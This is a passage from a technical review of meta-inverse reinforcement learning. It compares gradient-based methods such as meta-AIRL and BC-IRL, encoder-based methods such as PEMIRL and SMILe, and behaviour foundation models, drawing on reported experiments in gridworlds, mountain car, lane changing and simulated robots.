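The sum is the usual log-likelihood of the task's demonstrations. The penalty grows with the squared distance from the average, and λ sets its strength. The gradient is

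(expert's features) − (policy's features) − λ(θ_i − θ̄)

Gleave and Habryka's objective has a plus sign before the penalty, which would encourage the tasks to diverge, but their gradient has the correct minus sign. The two formulas also differ in scale, because the objective sums over demonstrations and the gradient averages over them. Summing makes the penalty matter less as the number of demonstrations grows, as data outweigh a Bayesian prior, while averaging keeps its weight constant.

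The penalty matters most when data are scarce. Suppose the expert picks A in the only demonstration of the earlier choice between A and B. Without a penalty, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference in reward grows, so the fit never converges. With λ = 0.1 and an average reward of 0 for both options, it converges to a difference of about 2.1, giving A a probability of 89 percent. If neither the expert nor the policy visits a state, only the penalty affects that state's reward, which moves to the average across tasks.

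The test environment was a 9 by 9 grid of walls, dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver, where each move had a 20% chance of going sideways. The three tasks used different reward functions, but all gave the same rewards for dirt, grass and lava. Function A made silver desirable and gold neutral, B did the opposite, and A+B made both desirable. The program received 1,000 demonstrations for two of the tasks and between 1 and 100 for the third. It was not given the cell types, so it had to learn a separate reward for every cell.

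All five runs were near-optimal after two demonstrations of the third task, and the best run needed only one. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 demonstrations even in its best run, and several runs still earned a negative total reward after 100. Pooling all the demonstrations to train one reward worked for A+B but never produced a positive total reward on A or B.

Gleave and Habryka tried three values of the penalty strength λ, and 0.1 worked best. Results varied more between runs at 0.01 and 1, although every setting came close to the optimum after 20 demonstrations. They compared these values on the same grid, so the two-demonstration result depends on a well-chosen λ. The tasks also shared one map, and a reward stored cell by cell would be useless on a different map.

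A year earlier, *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (Li and Burdick, 2017) used a similar idea. It assumes that a demonstrator has a baseline reward for every state and changes it as little as possible for each task. The method penalizes differences between the rewards themselves instead of between the weights that produce them. On random hilly terrains, with up to 16 tasks and ten demonstrations per task, sharing a baseline made the learned rewards correlate better with the true ones. The best penalty on average was the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small differences but only linearly with large ones, so it tolerates a big change in a few states, such as the goal.

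Li and Burdick also avoided solving an MDP at every step. Their network learns the sum of a state's reward and its discounted future value, and the program recovers the reward by subtracting the value of the best next step. This still requires the transition probabilities. They applied the method to six patients with spinal cord injuries, whose movements they divided into 80,000 states. The learned rewards had correlations between −0.39 and 0.50 with the ideal reward for the direction the physician requested. Li and Burdick took these correlations to measure how well each patient could follow instructions, but poor reward learning would also produce low correlations.

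### Reptile around adversarial IRL

For continuous environments, Gleave and Habryka decided against applying their penalty to the parameters of a reward network because a small change in some parameters can alter the predicted reward a lot, while a large change in others may hardly affect it. Li and Burdick's penalty on the rewards avoids this problem, although in a continuous environment a program could compute it only at sampled states.

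Gleave and Habryka instead meta-learned a starting point φ for the reward network. Their algorithm, meta-AIRL, repeats three operations:

1. Pick a training task and copy φ into a reward network for it.
2. Run N steps of adversarial IRL on the task's demonstrations, which changes the network's parameters from φ to θ_N.
3. Apply Reptile's outer update: φ ← φ + α(θ_N − φ).

They chose Reptile because it needs little compute, and adversarial IRL already needs a lot. Ghasemipour and colleagues later criticised gradient-based meta-IRL in *SMILe* for the amount of compute it requires.

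The starting point contains only reward parameters, but adversarial IRL also needs a policy to compare with the expert. A policy trained on another task would give the wrong comparison.

Gleave and Habryka built two versions to deal with this. One starts every task with a random policy, which should be enough if random actions reach most of the environment. In a harder environment, a random policy never gets near the goal, so the discriminator can separate it from the expert without learning much about the expert's reward. The other version stores a policy for each training task and resumes it when the task comes up again. But φ keeps changing in the meantime, so a stored policy may fit the current reward poorly. They therefore suggested training on a few tasks at a time.

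### The two-flag mountain car

They tested both versions on a variant of mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The car's position and speed are continuous, so the state space is infinite. This variant has a flag on the mountain at each side. Reaching the goal flag earns 100 points, touching the other one loses 100, and either ends the episode. The car also receives a small penalty for using its engine.

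In the fixed condition, the goal was always on the left in one task and always on the right in the other. Meta-AIRL and single-task adversarial IRL both produced near-optimal policies. Meta-learning had little to improve because the car always drove the same way in each task, so one demonstration showed nearly everything there was to learn.

In the variable condition, the goal changed sides at random between episodes. The goal was the red flag in one task and the blue flag in the other, and the state included both flags' positions. Single-task adversarial IRL could not reliably find a good solution even with 100 demonstrations, and meta-AIRL failed too.

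The plotted values are the best of five runs, so the near-optimal results in the fixed condition show what the methods can achieve, not what they usually achieve. In the variable condition, both methods did poorly even in their best runs. The program also adapted to a task it had already seen in meta-training, so success would not have shown that the starting point helps with new tasks.

#### Why the outer loop failed with the inner loop

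Reptile updates φ using only θ_N − φ, the change that the inner loop makes. Suppose a reward has one weight, whose correct value is 1 in one task and 3 in another. If the inner loop covers half the distance to the correct value, the updates move φ to 2, which is close to both. If the inner loop ends at values unrelated to the demonstrations, φ drifts at random. More training tasks would not fix this, because their changes would be uninformative too.

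Meta-learning can therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed only when the inner method works with many demonstrations and fails with few. SpriteWorld met both conditions, since training from scratch eventually caught up with MandRIL. The fixed mountain car was too easy, and the variable one was too hard for the inner method.

Gleave and Habryka attributed the failure to the expert's two modes of behaviour, driving left in some episodes and right in others. They conjectured that adversarial IRL suffers from something like mode collapse in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which also train a generator against a discriminator. A collapsed image generator produces only a few kinds of picture, however varied its training data, and the car's policy might similarly learn to drive to one side only. The state includes both flags' positions, so a policy network could represent the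 correct rule, and the difficulty must have been in learning it.

They did not test the conjecture, for example by trying the improved GAN training methods they recommended for future work. They also concluded that adversarial IRL does well only when the optimal policy has a single mode, which is a broad claim to base on one environment.

Even when adversarial IRL learned a good policy, training a new policy on the learned reward still failed from most random starting points. Gleave and Habryka described this as the reward overfitting to the policy trained alongside it. By the end of training, that policy behaves much like the expert, so the discriminator receives mostly examples of competent behaviour. A new policy starts out behaving incompetently, and the final reward may not give useful guidance for that behaviour.

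This is a serious problem for meta-learning a reward, because the reward is supposed to be the part that carries over. Gleave and Habryka suggested meta-learning the policy along with the reward, but thought this would first require much better meta-reinforcement learning.

### Meta-learning the policy as well

Wang, Li and Chan tried it three years later in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*. They applied Reptile to both networks, so a new task begins with a trained reward and a trained policy. Their method is also called Meta-AIRL.

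The agent had to change lanes in simulated traffic. At each step, it chose which gap between vehicles to aim for and whether to move over now. The state consisted of 44 numbers, including the positions, speeds and accelerations of the car and its neighbours. Meta-training used two driving styles, conservative and neutral, with 3,000 simulated demonstrations each. The new task was an aggressive style, with 5 to 50 demonstrations.

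The inner loop updated the discriminator 50 times for every policy update, because a policy can learn little from a poor reward. The outer loop moved the starting reward 50 percent of the way towards the average adapted reward, and it moved the starting policy 25 percent. Meta-training lasted 2,500 iterations, and adapting to the aggressive style took ten more.

Wang, Li and Chan compared the adapted model with two others. One trained on both styles together before fine-tuning, and the other ran adversarial IRL from scratch. With about ten demonstrations, Meta-AIRL completed nearly all lane changes, and its success rate rose faster than either alternative's. They also compared the distributions of speed and acceleration with the expert's over 300 test episodes. In this table, a smaller number means a closer match:

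| Quantity | Meta-AIRL | Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Adversarial IRL from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Maximum speed | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Minimum acceleration | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Minimum speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Meta-AIRL's deviations are 27 to 56 percent smaller than pretraining's. Its reported total reward is also higher, but this is weaker evidence because the reward comes from the learned discriminator.

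These results show that gradient-based meta-learning can work with adversarial IRL in a continuous state space when the inner loop makes progress. On the training styles, the discriminator eventually could not distinguish the policy from the expert, as intended, and nearly every lane change succeeded.

They are also evidence against the broad claim about single-mode policies. The demonstrations included waiting for a gap, accelerating to overtake and abandoning the manoeuvre, so the right behaviour depended on the traffic much as it had depended on the flags. However, each training style had 30 times as many demonstrations as the largest mountain car test, and the agent chose from a few discrete decisions rather than continuous forces.

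Training a fresh policy is still an open problem, since the adapted policy always started from the meta-learned one. The experiment also does not separate the effects of the two starting points, so a good starting policy alone might explain much of the gain. It used only two training styles and one test style, all from the same simulator. No later published work appears to have used MAML or Reptile as an outer loop around adversarial IRL.

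### Rewards that can train a new agent

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, tested the fresh-policy problem on Meta-World's simulated robot arm. They split the reward into a known part, such as reaching a target behind a wall, and an unknown part that should apply to every task, such as moving at a certain speed. They used adversarial IRL to learn only the unknown part.

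The learner had 60,000 expert trajectories for a single task, and its policy reached the desired speed during training. But when Glazer and colleagues trained a new agent on the final reward, the agent did not move at that speed, even on the same task with the same target. It still completed the task because it received the known part of the reward directly.

To address this, they trained one shared reward network on several tasks, each with its own policy. Fitting many experts at once makes the network less likely to depend on details of one task. When all the training data came from one kind of task, new agents on that kind reached 82 to 93 percent of the target speed, but only 20 to 50 percent on four other kinds. With more varied training tasks, the learned reward carried over to tasks outside the training set.

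The method does not adapt to new tasks by gradient descent, and someone must write the task-specific part of the reward. But it shows that multi-task training can improve a reward even when demonstrations are plentiful. Single-task adversarial IRL sometimes passes this test, as Fu and colleagues showed with the simulated ant.

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed the training signal for the reward network. They argued that maximum entropy methods give high rewards only near the demonstrated states. In their example, a point has to move to the centre of a square, and the reward learned by maximum entropy is high along the four demonstrated paths instead of rising towards the centre from every direction.

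BC-IRL uses MAML's two loops within a single task. The inner loop improves the policy's parameters θ on the current reward R_ψ, and the outer loop adjusts the reward's parameters ψ so that the improved policy acts more like the expert:

θ′ = θ + α · (policy gradient for reward R_ψ)

minimise over ψ: average of (π_θ′(s) − expert's action)²

Suppose the policy outputs 0 where the expert chose 1, and the inner step moves that output by 0.1ψ. The outer loss is then (0.1ψ − 1)², whose slope is −0.2 at ψ = 0. The outer loop therefore increases ψ, and the next policy update moves the action towards the expert's. The policy trains only on the reward, so it never copies the expert's actions directly.

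The reward has to guide the policy through all the states it explores, including poor ones far from the demonstrations. On two continuous robot control tasks, policies trained on these rewards succeeded more than twice as often as the baselines in the hardest tests with new starting points and goals. These policies needed no demonstrations for the new settings.

BC-IRL addresses the fresh-policy problem more directly than meta-learning a starting policy does, but its outer loop has to differentiate through the policy update, which rules out some common reinforcement learning algorithms, such as soft actor-critic. It also learns from one task at a time, so using it to learn a shared starting point would require a third loop around the other two.

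### Simpler inner loops

MAML has also produced rewards for continuous environments using ordinary classification in the inner loop. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise from a camera image whether a task is complete. The network adapts to a new task by taking a gradient step on five images of success. The reward is the predicted probability of success, or zero if that probability is below a threshold.

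A gradient step on successes alone could train the classifier to label everything a success. The outer loop prevents this by testing the adapted classifier on both successes and failures. Because the inner loop never runs a policy, it has a clear target and avoids the noise of reinforcement learning.

Xie and colleagues trained a classifier for a real robot arm on 122 arrangements of object pairs, with about 25 images of success and 45 of failure for each. Planning with the classifier worked better than planning with distance to the example images. In a simulated 3D environment, agents trained on the classifier's reward reached the right object in 77.8 percent of 45 trials, compared with 33 percent when the reward came from comparing pixels and 44 percent when it came from comparing another network's features.

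In a simulated task with a rope of beads, the median distance from the desired shape was 0.27 with the classifier, 0.54 with pixel comparison, and 0.16 with a reward that used the beads' true positions. In most of the rope tasks that went badly, the policy earned a high reward by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. Such a classifier also cannot replace IRL in every task. For example, images of a finished table setting show where the fork belongs, but not how carefully the robot should carry the glasses.

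In *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), the agent also learns from examples of success. An ordinary classifier may give almost no reward to anything short of success, so *MURAL* uses MAML within a single task to get a classifier that stays uncertain about unfamiliar states, which gives the agent a reason to explore them.

To score a state, the method fits the classifier twice, once with the state labelled a success and once with it labelled a failure. It then compares how well each label fits. If every state has its own parameter, the reward is

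(G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

where G is the number of success examples in that state and N is the number of times the policy has visited it. An unvisited state with no examples gets 0.5, and after eight visits it gets 0.1. A neural network also gives more reward to states that resemble the examples.

Fitting a network twice for every state would take far too long. Li and colleagues therefore treated each state-label pair as a MAML task and learned a starting point from which one gradient step approximates the full fit. The method solved simulated mazes and robot tasks, including one with a multi-fingered hand. Taking the same step without meta-training worked much worse.

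Penalties like Gleave and Habryka's have also remained useful in continuous environments. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested one such penalty on three simulated robots, Half-Cheetah, Walker and Hopper.

The 2026 experiments in *Generalize and Guide* suggest that a meta-learned starting point might still help adversarial IRL when demonstrations are few and starting conditions vary. In that setting, adversarial IRL trained on demonstrations from many tasks succeeded in 26.1 percent of attempts on average, ranging from 9.1 percent at stacking blocks to 42.9 percent in a maze. Copying actions with a policy that takes a demonstration as input did better, at 40.7 percent.

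With 200 demonstrations of the target task, three simpler methods, including GAIL, averaged 70 percent on five of the tasks. The tasks are therefore hard with few demonstrations but much easier with many, so meta-learning could help. The comparison did not include a gradient-based meta-IRL method.

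## Inferring the task from demonstrations without gradient steps

Ghasemipour and colleagues objected to the amount of computation Gleave and Habryka's meta-AIRL requires, because each task needs its own discriminator and policy, trained against each other, both in meta-training and at test time. They proposed instead training an encoder, a network that maps demonstrations to a short list of numbers describing the task. The reward and the policy take these numbers as an extra input. Inferring the reward for a new task then takes one pass through the encoder and no gradient steps.

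Yu and colleagues took the same approach, also in 2019. It was not obvious that this would work for rewards, since the demonstration-conditioned baselines in the MandRIL experiments had overfitted badly.

### A reward with a hidden task variable

Yu and colleagues' method is called PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning). It has three parts, all of them neural networks:

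- The inference network q(m|τ) reads a trajectory τ and outputs a probability distribution over the context m.
- The reward f(s, a, m) scores a state and action in that context.
- The policy π(a|s, m) chooses actions in that context.

The discriminator comes from adversarial IRL, with m as an extra input to the reward and the policy. The reward keeps Fu and colleagues' split into a state-only part and a shaping part, both of which also depend on m.

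The training data can be an unsorted pile of demonstrations, with no record of which task each one belongs to. MAML needs that record because its inner and outer loops use different demonstrations of the same task. One iteration of PEMIRL has five operations:

1. Draw demonstrations and infer a context m from each.
2. Run the policy with each m to produce new trajectories.
3. Train the inference network to recover m from the trajectory that the policy produced with it.
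4. Update the reward so that trajectories reveal m more clearly, and so that the discriminator separates the expert's steps from the policy's.
5. Train the policy on the reward that the discriminator defines.

Operation 3 and the first half of operation 4 make the reward depend on the context. Suppose half of the demonstrations lead to a door on the left and half to a door on the right. A reward that values both doors equally fits the full set of demonstrations quite well, but a policy trained on it goes left half the time, regardless of m. Such a reward is useless for a new demonstration because it is the same for every task.

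Yu and colleagues therefore added a term for the mutual information between the context and the trajectory, which measures how much the trajectory reveals about m:

I(m; τ) = E( log p(m|τ) − log p(m) )

The exact probability p(m|τ) is unknown, so the inference network's estimate q(m|τ) replaces it. If log p(m) is treated as a constant, the remaining objective is to maximise the average of log q(m|τ).

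If two contexts are equally common and the reward ignores them, the trajectory reveals nothing about m, and the best average log-probability an inference network can assign to the correct m is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the reward makes the policy choose the door that matches m 90 percent of the time, a well-trained network reaches 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.33. The mutual information rises from 0 to 0.37. The reward update pushes it up by raising the reward of trajectories from which m is easier to recognise than average and lowering the reward of the others.

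Both information updates need trajectories from the maximum entropy distribution defined by the current reward, but PEMIRL samples them from its policy. Yu and colleagues proved that the two distributions match if the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is fully optimal for the current reward. In practice, the program only partially updates the policy before the reward changes again, so they match only approximately even in a deterministic environment. When outcomes are random, the trajectory formula also overweights lucky outcomes, as in Gleave and Toyer's example of the risky shortcut.

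To test how much the assumption of deterministic dynamics matters, Yu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre to each move in a maze of 60 by 100 centimetres. PEMIRL's average return was −17.4, compared with −30.6 for an imitation policy. The method therefore tolerates slight randomness, but noise this small could rarely turn a good decision into a bad outcome, and the assumption is most harmful when that happens.

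### Changing the environment after the demonstration

The experiments used four simulated tasks with continuous states and actions: steering a point around a barrier, making a four-legged ant walk, sweeping an object to a target with a robot arm, and pushing a mug with another arm. In each task, the program received one demonstration and then had to act.

Inferring a reward brought little benefit when the environment stayed the same. PEMIRL's policy scored −27.2 at pushing the mug, and two imitation methods with the same kind of encoder scored −27.6 and −28.1. On the ant, PEMIRL scored 846, slightly less than the 872 of the better imitation method. It was clearly ahead only at sweeping, with −74 against −87. Ordinary adversarial IRL, trained on all the demonstrations without a context, reached only 128 on the ant because it learned an average of conflicting tasks.

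In the harder tests, Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration. They moved the barrier to the other side of the maze, and they disabled and shortened the ant's front legs, as Fu and colleagues had done. They then compared reusing an existing policy with training a new one on the inferred reward. Meta-InfoGAIL, shown in the table, is an adversarial imitation method with an encoder.

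| What the agent used | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that imitates the demonstration | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| Policy from Meta-InfoGAIL | −29.4 | −51.1 |
| Policy from PEMIRL | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy, reward from ordinary adversarial IRL | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy, reward from Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| New policy, reward from PEMIRL | −9.0 | 152.6 |
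| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

PEMIRL's own policy failed as badly as the imitation policies because it kept steering towards the side where the opening had been. Only a new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward found the route on the other side, so the encoder alone does not explain the success. Adversarial IRL had failed the same test, training a new policy on the learned reward, in Gleave and Habryka's mountain car.

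Training the new policy took 5.4 million steps in the maze and 18 million with the ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million using the true reward. An encoder infers the reward with almost no computation, but an agent that faces new dynamics still has to learn a policy for that reward, which takes most of the computation.

The maze is stronger evidence of generalization to new tasks than the ant, since Yu and colleagues trained on 100 goal positions and tested on others. The ant has only two tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards, so its test introduced a new body rather than a new task. After training on many demonstrations, PEMIRL used a single demonstration in the ant test to reach 46 percent of the expert's score, close to the 41 percent of attainable reward that Fu and colleagues reached with single-task adversarial IRL.

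Without the information term, the return in the changed maze fell from −14.1 to −39.2, which is worse than the return from a reward that ignores the task. PEMIRL scored −9.0 rather than −14.1 in the main results, apparently on the same test, so small differences between its scores mean little. The number of entries in the context mattered less, with returns of −10.6, −14.1 and −15.4 for one, three and five entries, all well above the best alternative.

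### SMILe: an encoder trained by the discriminator

Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, SMILe, uses a set of demonstrations as the context C. The encoder's output does not depend on the order of the demonstrations. The encoder is trained only through the discriminator, which receives steps from both the experts and the policy and so gets a much clearer signal about what distinguishes one task from another. The policy takes the finished encoding as input and learns to use it.

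SMILe has no information term, and unlike PEMIRL it requires demonstrations grouped by task. For each task, the discriminator compares the expert's steps with the policy's steps, given the same context. A policy that ignored the context would mix behavior from different tasks, and the discriminator could easily distinguish its steps from those of any one expert.

SMILe's other innovation is to train both networks on stored trajectories, which avoids collecting new ones for every task after each policy update. In theory, this requires a correction because older policies produced the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues omitted the correction, as earlier work had done without harm, and saw no loss of performance.

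In one test, the simulated Half-Cheetah had to run at the speed shown in one to four demonstrations. The comparison method, meta-behavioural cloning, has the same encoder and policy but learns by copying the expert's actions. The table gives the average error in speed when the training demonstrations kept only one step in twenty.

| Demonstrations per training task | Meta-behavioural cloning | SMILe | SMILe without the expert's actions |
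|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.931 | 0.181 | 0.186 |
| 16 | 0.643 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| 64 | 0.468 | 0.102 | 0.121 |

With 4 demonstrations per task, SMILe was more accurate than cloning with 64. It was almost as accurate when given only the expert's states, which is useful for learning from recordings that lack motor commands. However, the training speeds ranged from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and each test speed was halfway between two of them, so the encoder only had to interpolate. The error of 0.181 was still larger than the gap between neighbouring training speeds.

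Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested whether a policy could infer the dynamics from a demonstration. They varied the physics of the two-legged Walker, trained on 50 versions and tested on 25 others. From a single demonstration, SMILe reached an average return of 3,107, against 1,290 for cloning. On a scale where 0 is a policy trained only on the standard Walker and 1 is a separate expert for each version, SMILe scored 0.71 and cloning −0.40. A version of DAgger scored 0.28, although it could query the experts during training. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggested that small errors in copied actions make the Walker fall, whereas SMILe's policy learns to reach the states the expert reaches and so stays upright.

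Another experiment tested whether the encoder could combine several demonstrations. An ant saw two lists of four numbers and had to walk to one of two places, following a rule that it could infer only by comparing up to eight demonstrations. SMILe chose correctly 68 percent of the time and cloning 50 percent, which is chance.

All these results concern policies. Ghasemipour and colleagues did not train a new agent on the learned reward. They wrote that adversarial methods that recover only a policy are more accurately called imitation learning. In their view, maximum entropy IRL works well because it matches the states and actions the expert visits, and recovering a reward is secondary.

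SMILe's reward may not be usable after training. Its discriminator is a general classifier D, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). If the policy matched the expert perfectly, D would be one half everywhere and the reward would be zero everywhere. Yu and colleagues gave the same explanation for why Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator failed as a reward in the changed maze. PEMIRL avoids this problem because its discriminator includes the policy's own probabilities, so f can still vary when D is one half everywhere. SMILe is therefore good evidence that an encoder can identify a task, but not that it can recover a reward for use elsewhere.

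### Skills within a task

A single task code describes the whole episode, which is crude for a task with several stages. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a second code for the skill in use, which can change at every step. A high-level policy picks the skill from the state, the previous skill and the task code, and a low-level policy then picks the action. One information term links the task code to the whole trajectory, as in PEMIRL, and another links each skill to the steps that lead up to it. The demonstrations need no labels for tasks or skills.

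In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to do four jobs in the right order, such as moving the kettle and operating the microwave. There were 24 possible sequences. The method scored 353, compared with 400 for the human demonstrators. It scored 84 without the task code and 212 with GAIL in place of adversarial IRL. On a task where an ant had to pass through an intermediate point on its way to a goal, the method scored 1,531, compared with 1,593 for the expert and 534 for the method without the task code.

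It also outperformed PEMIRL, SMILe and a version of MAML on all four test environments, with the largest gaps on the ant and in the kitchen. The MAML version did worst on the harder tasks, even though it had demonstrations of every test task and the other methods did not. This may be because its inner loop was behavioural cloning, which accumulates errors on long tasks. The other methods also received the correct task code in the tests, so they never had to infer it from a new demonstration. The comparison is therefore better evidence that skills help than that encoders adapt better than gradient steps.

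The skills were useful outside the original tasks. In two new mazes with a reward only at the goal, an agent that started with the learned low-level policies learned much faster than agents that started from scratch. The main drawback is complexity, since the system has five networks and the researchers had to tune how often each is updated relative to the others.

### Behaviour foundation models

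PEMIRL and SMILe learn from demonstrations of many tasks. A behaviour foundation model instead trains on recordings of an agent exploring one environment, with no demonstrations or rewards. It learns in advance how to pursue a family of rewards, so a demonstration is needed only to select one of them. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to imitate a new behaviour within seconds.

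The method starts from the successor measure, which is the discounted time a policy will spend in each state after a given action. The value of the action is the sum, over all states, of that time multiplied by the state's reward. The successor measure depends on the environment and the policy but not on the reward, so it can be learned before anyone specifies a task.

A continuous environment has infinitely many states, so the model approximates the successor measure with two networks:

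(time spent at s′ after action a in state s) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

The left-hand side is relative to how common s′ is in the exploration data. The backward network B describes the state s′ with a list of d numbers, and the forward network F describes where the policy will go from the current state. The list z, also of length d, identifies both a reward and the policy that pursues it. For a known reward r, it is

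z = average of r(s) B(s) over the exploration data

The estimated value of an action is then F(s, a, z) · z, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. This extends generalized policy improvement from given features and a few stored policies to learned features and a continuous family of policies.

With a demonstration in place of a known reward, Pirotta and colleagues rewarded each state according to how much more often the expert visits it than the exploration data does. The frequency in the exploration data then cancels out of the formula, leaving

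z = average of B(s) over the demonstrated states

Suppose B is (1, 0) for the kitchen and (0.5, 0.5) for the hallway, and the demonstration spends one step in the hallway and two in the kitchen. Averaging B over these steps gives a z of about (0.83, 0.17). If F is (6, 2) for turning left and (3, 7) for turning right, the dot products of F and z give the two actions values of about 5.3 and 3.7. The agent therefore turns left, and it needs no training or planner to calculate this.

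Pirotta and colleagues tested this on 21 tasks across a maze and three simulated walking robots, with one demonstration per task. The simple average reached 68.8 percent of the expert's return in less than five seconds. The best conventional method that trains a new agent for each task reached 70.0 percent but took about seven hours. Behavioural cloning reached 30.9 percent. The best version, at 76.6 percent, updates z at every step to aim for the state the expert reached ten steps later. However, it can only follow a single demonstration and cannot continue past its end.

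#### The limits of the reward class

The speed depends on the model learning policies only for rewards of the form φ(s) · z, where the features φ come from B. The features are non-linear in the state, but the reward is a weighted sum of them, as in Abbeel and Ng's work and in a meta-learned network that adapts only its last layer. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) described the extreme case in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*. If the true reward is unrelated to every learned feature, its projection onto the features is zero, and z carries no information about the task. With a less extreme mismatch, the projection loses part of the reward without any warning.

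PEMIRL's reward network avoids this restriction because it takes the state and the context together and can combine them in any way. Its reward is also meant to describe a goal, whereas the reward in the simple version of the method by Pirotta and colleagues records where the expert spent time. They noted that imperfections in the model can keep the policy below the expert's level even with unlimited demonstrations. Each environment also needs its own model.

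In principle, enough features and complete exploration data would let the model represent any reward. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that with limited features and incomplete data, the model's family of policies tends to collapse into a few that do badly on useful tasks. Random exploration is especially unhelpful for a humanoid because it mostly falls over.

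Their model, Meta Motivo, therefore also learns from motion-capture recordings of people. It encodes each recording as the average of B over its states, as Pirotta and colleagues encoded a demonstration. A discriminator that takes this code as input rewards the matching policy for visiting the same states as the recording. This is close to SMILe's design, except that the code comes from the forward-backward model instead of a separate encoder. The model controls a simulated body with 23 moving parts, and it can copy a motion, reach a pose or pursue a given reward without further training. Tirinzoni and colleagues found it competitive with methods built for each type of task.

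*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (December 2024) describes the original forward-backward method as effective only on toy problems and fairly simple locomotion. It reports that, on one group of benchmarks, an improved version matched agents trained on single tasks with full access to the rewards.

#### When the dynamics change

F predicts where a policy will go in the environment that produced the exploration data, so its predictions are wrong if friction or body weight changes. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) adds a transformer that encodes the dynamics from a sequence of observations, the same idea as encoding a task from a demonstration. The method requires exploration data from environments with varied dynamics.

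Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, used data from only one environment. They changed how the program chooses z. The ordinary choice minimises the average difference between the policy's actions and the expert's over the demonstrated states. Theirs minimises the worst average that a limited change in the dynamics could cause:

minimise over z: the maximum, over permitted dynamics, of the average imitation error

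Small changes in the dynamics can add up. If each transition probability distribution shifts by at most ε′, the distribution of visited states can shift by up to γε′/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 0.05, this bound is 0.45, so the agent could spend nearly half its time in different states.

The faster of the two methods computes a worst-case average error by moving a fixed share of the weight to the demonstrated state with the largest error. Suppose four equally common states have errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The ordinary average is 0.3, but moving a fifth of the total weight from the low errors to the high one raises it to 0.46. The program therefore favors a z without such large errors, even if its ordinary average is slightly worse. The slower method also requires that the expert could have visited the reweighted states under some permitted dynamics, which makes the choice of z less cautious.

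The experiments covered 60 combinations of task and exploration data, with four demonstrations each, under varying gravity, body mass, friction, ground stiffness and motor strength. As these changes grew, both methods lost less performance than the standard one, and the slower of the two did best in most settings. Choosing z took the two methods 5 and 10 minutes, compared with 1 minute for the standard method and more than 5 hours for methods that learn each task separately. There was no clear difference between the versions with only 100,000 steps of exploration data, but there was a consistent one with a million.

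The demonstrations also came from a behaviour foundation model, so they showed behaviour that such models can produce. Human demonstrations may be harder to match. The method also solves a different problem from PEMIRL's. It picks the most tolerant policy from an existing family within minutes, whereas PEMIRL's agent spent 18 million steps learning to crawl on two legs. Changing z will not help if no policy in the family can move with disabled legs.

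### What gradient steps could still add

An encoder is fixed once training ends. Given a demonstration unlike any in the training set, it still outputs a context, without checking that the resulting reward explains the demonstration. A gradient step on the IRL loss includes that check, because the loss measures how improbable the demonstration is under the current reward. With enough data, repeated steps can also move the reward far from its starting point, and MandRIL kept improving for up to 20 steps.

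The experiments with encoders give little evidence that they work on tasks outside the training distribution, because SMILe's test speeds lay between its training speeds and PEMIRL's new maze goals came from the same distribution as the old ones. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the failure of context-based policies outside their training distribution as a known limitation and proposes reusable skills as a remedy. More demonstrations may not help either. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that giving SMILe's encoder several demonstrations instead of one made very little difference on the Half-Cheetah, although one demonstration may already show the target speed well enough.

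An agent that has inferred a reward can also keep improving by practising. Yu and colleagues gave this as the main advantage over one-shot imitation, which produces a policy but leaves nothing further to optimise. But practice improves only the policy, so if the encoder has inferred the wrong task, the agent gets better at that task instead of the demonstrated one.

Behaviour foundation models allow a more direct comparison, because one can compute z in one pass and then adjust it by gradient descent. Pirotta and colleagues tried three such adjustments using only a single demonstration, all starting from the simple average, and none improved on the average's score of 68.8 percent. Making the expert's actions more probable scored about the same, at 68.2 percent, while matching the expert's features or predicted future states scored between 50 and 60 percent.

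Sikchi and colleagues got a different result by giving the agent new information. Their agents tried policies in the environment, observed the true reward and adjusted z accordingly. One of their two methods runs several policies with slightly different values of z from the same state, then moves z towards those that earned more. Within 20 episodes, it improved returns by about 10 percent on four simpler environments and about 40 percent on the humanoid. This method needs a simulator that can be reset to any state, so it can't be used on most physical robots.

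Adjusting z, a list of a few hundred numbers, worked much better than adjusting the policy network's millions of weights. Fine-tuning all the weights lowered performance at first, and the humanoid agent lost its abilities within a few steps and did not quickly regain them. Agents that started from a random z instead of the inferred one took much longer to catch up, if they did at all. In the original MAML experiments, by contrast, adapting a context vector by gradient descent failed on the Half-Cheetah. A pretrained family of policies appears to make the search much easier.

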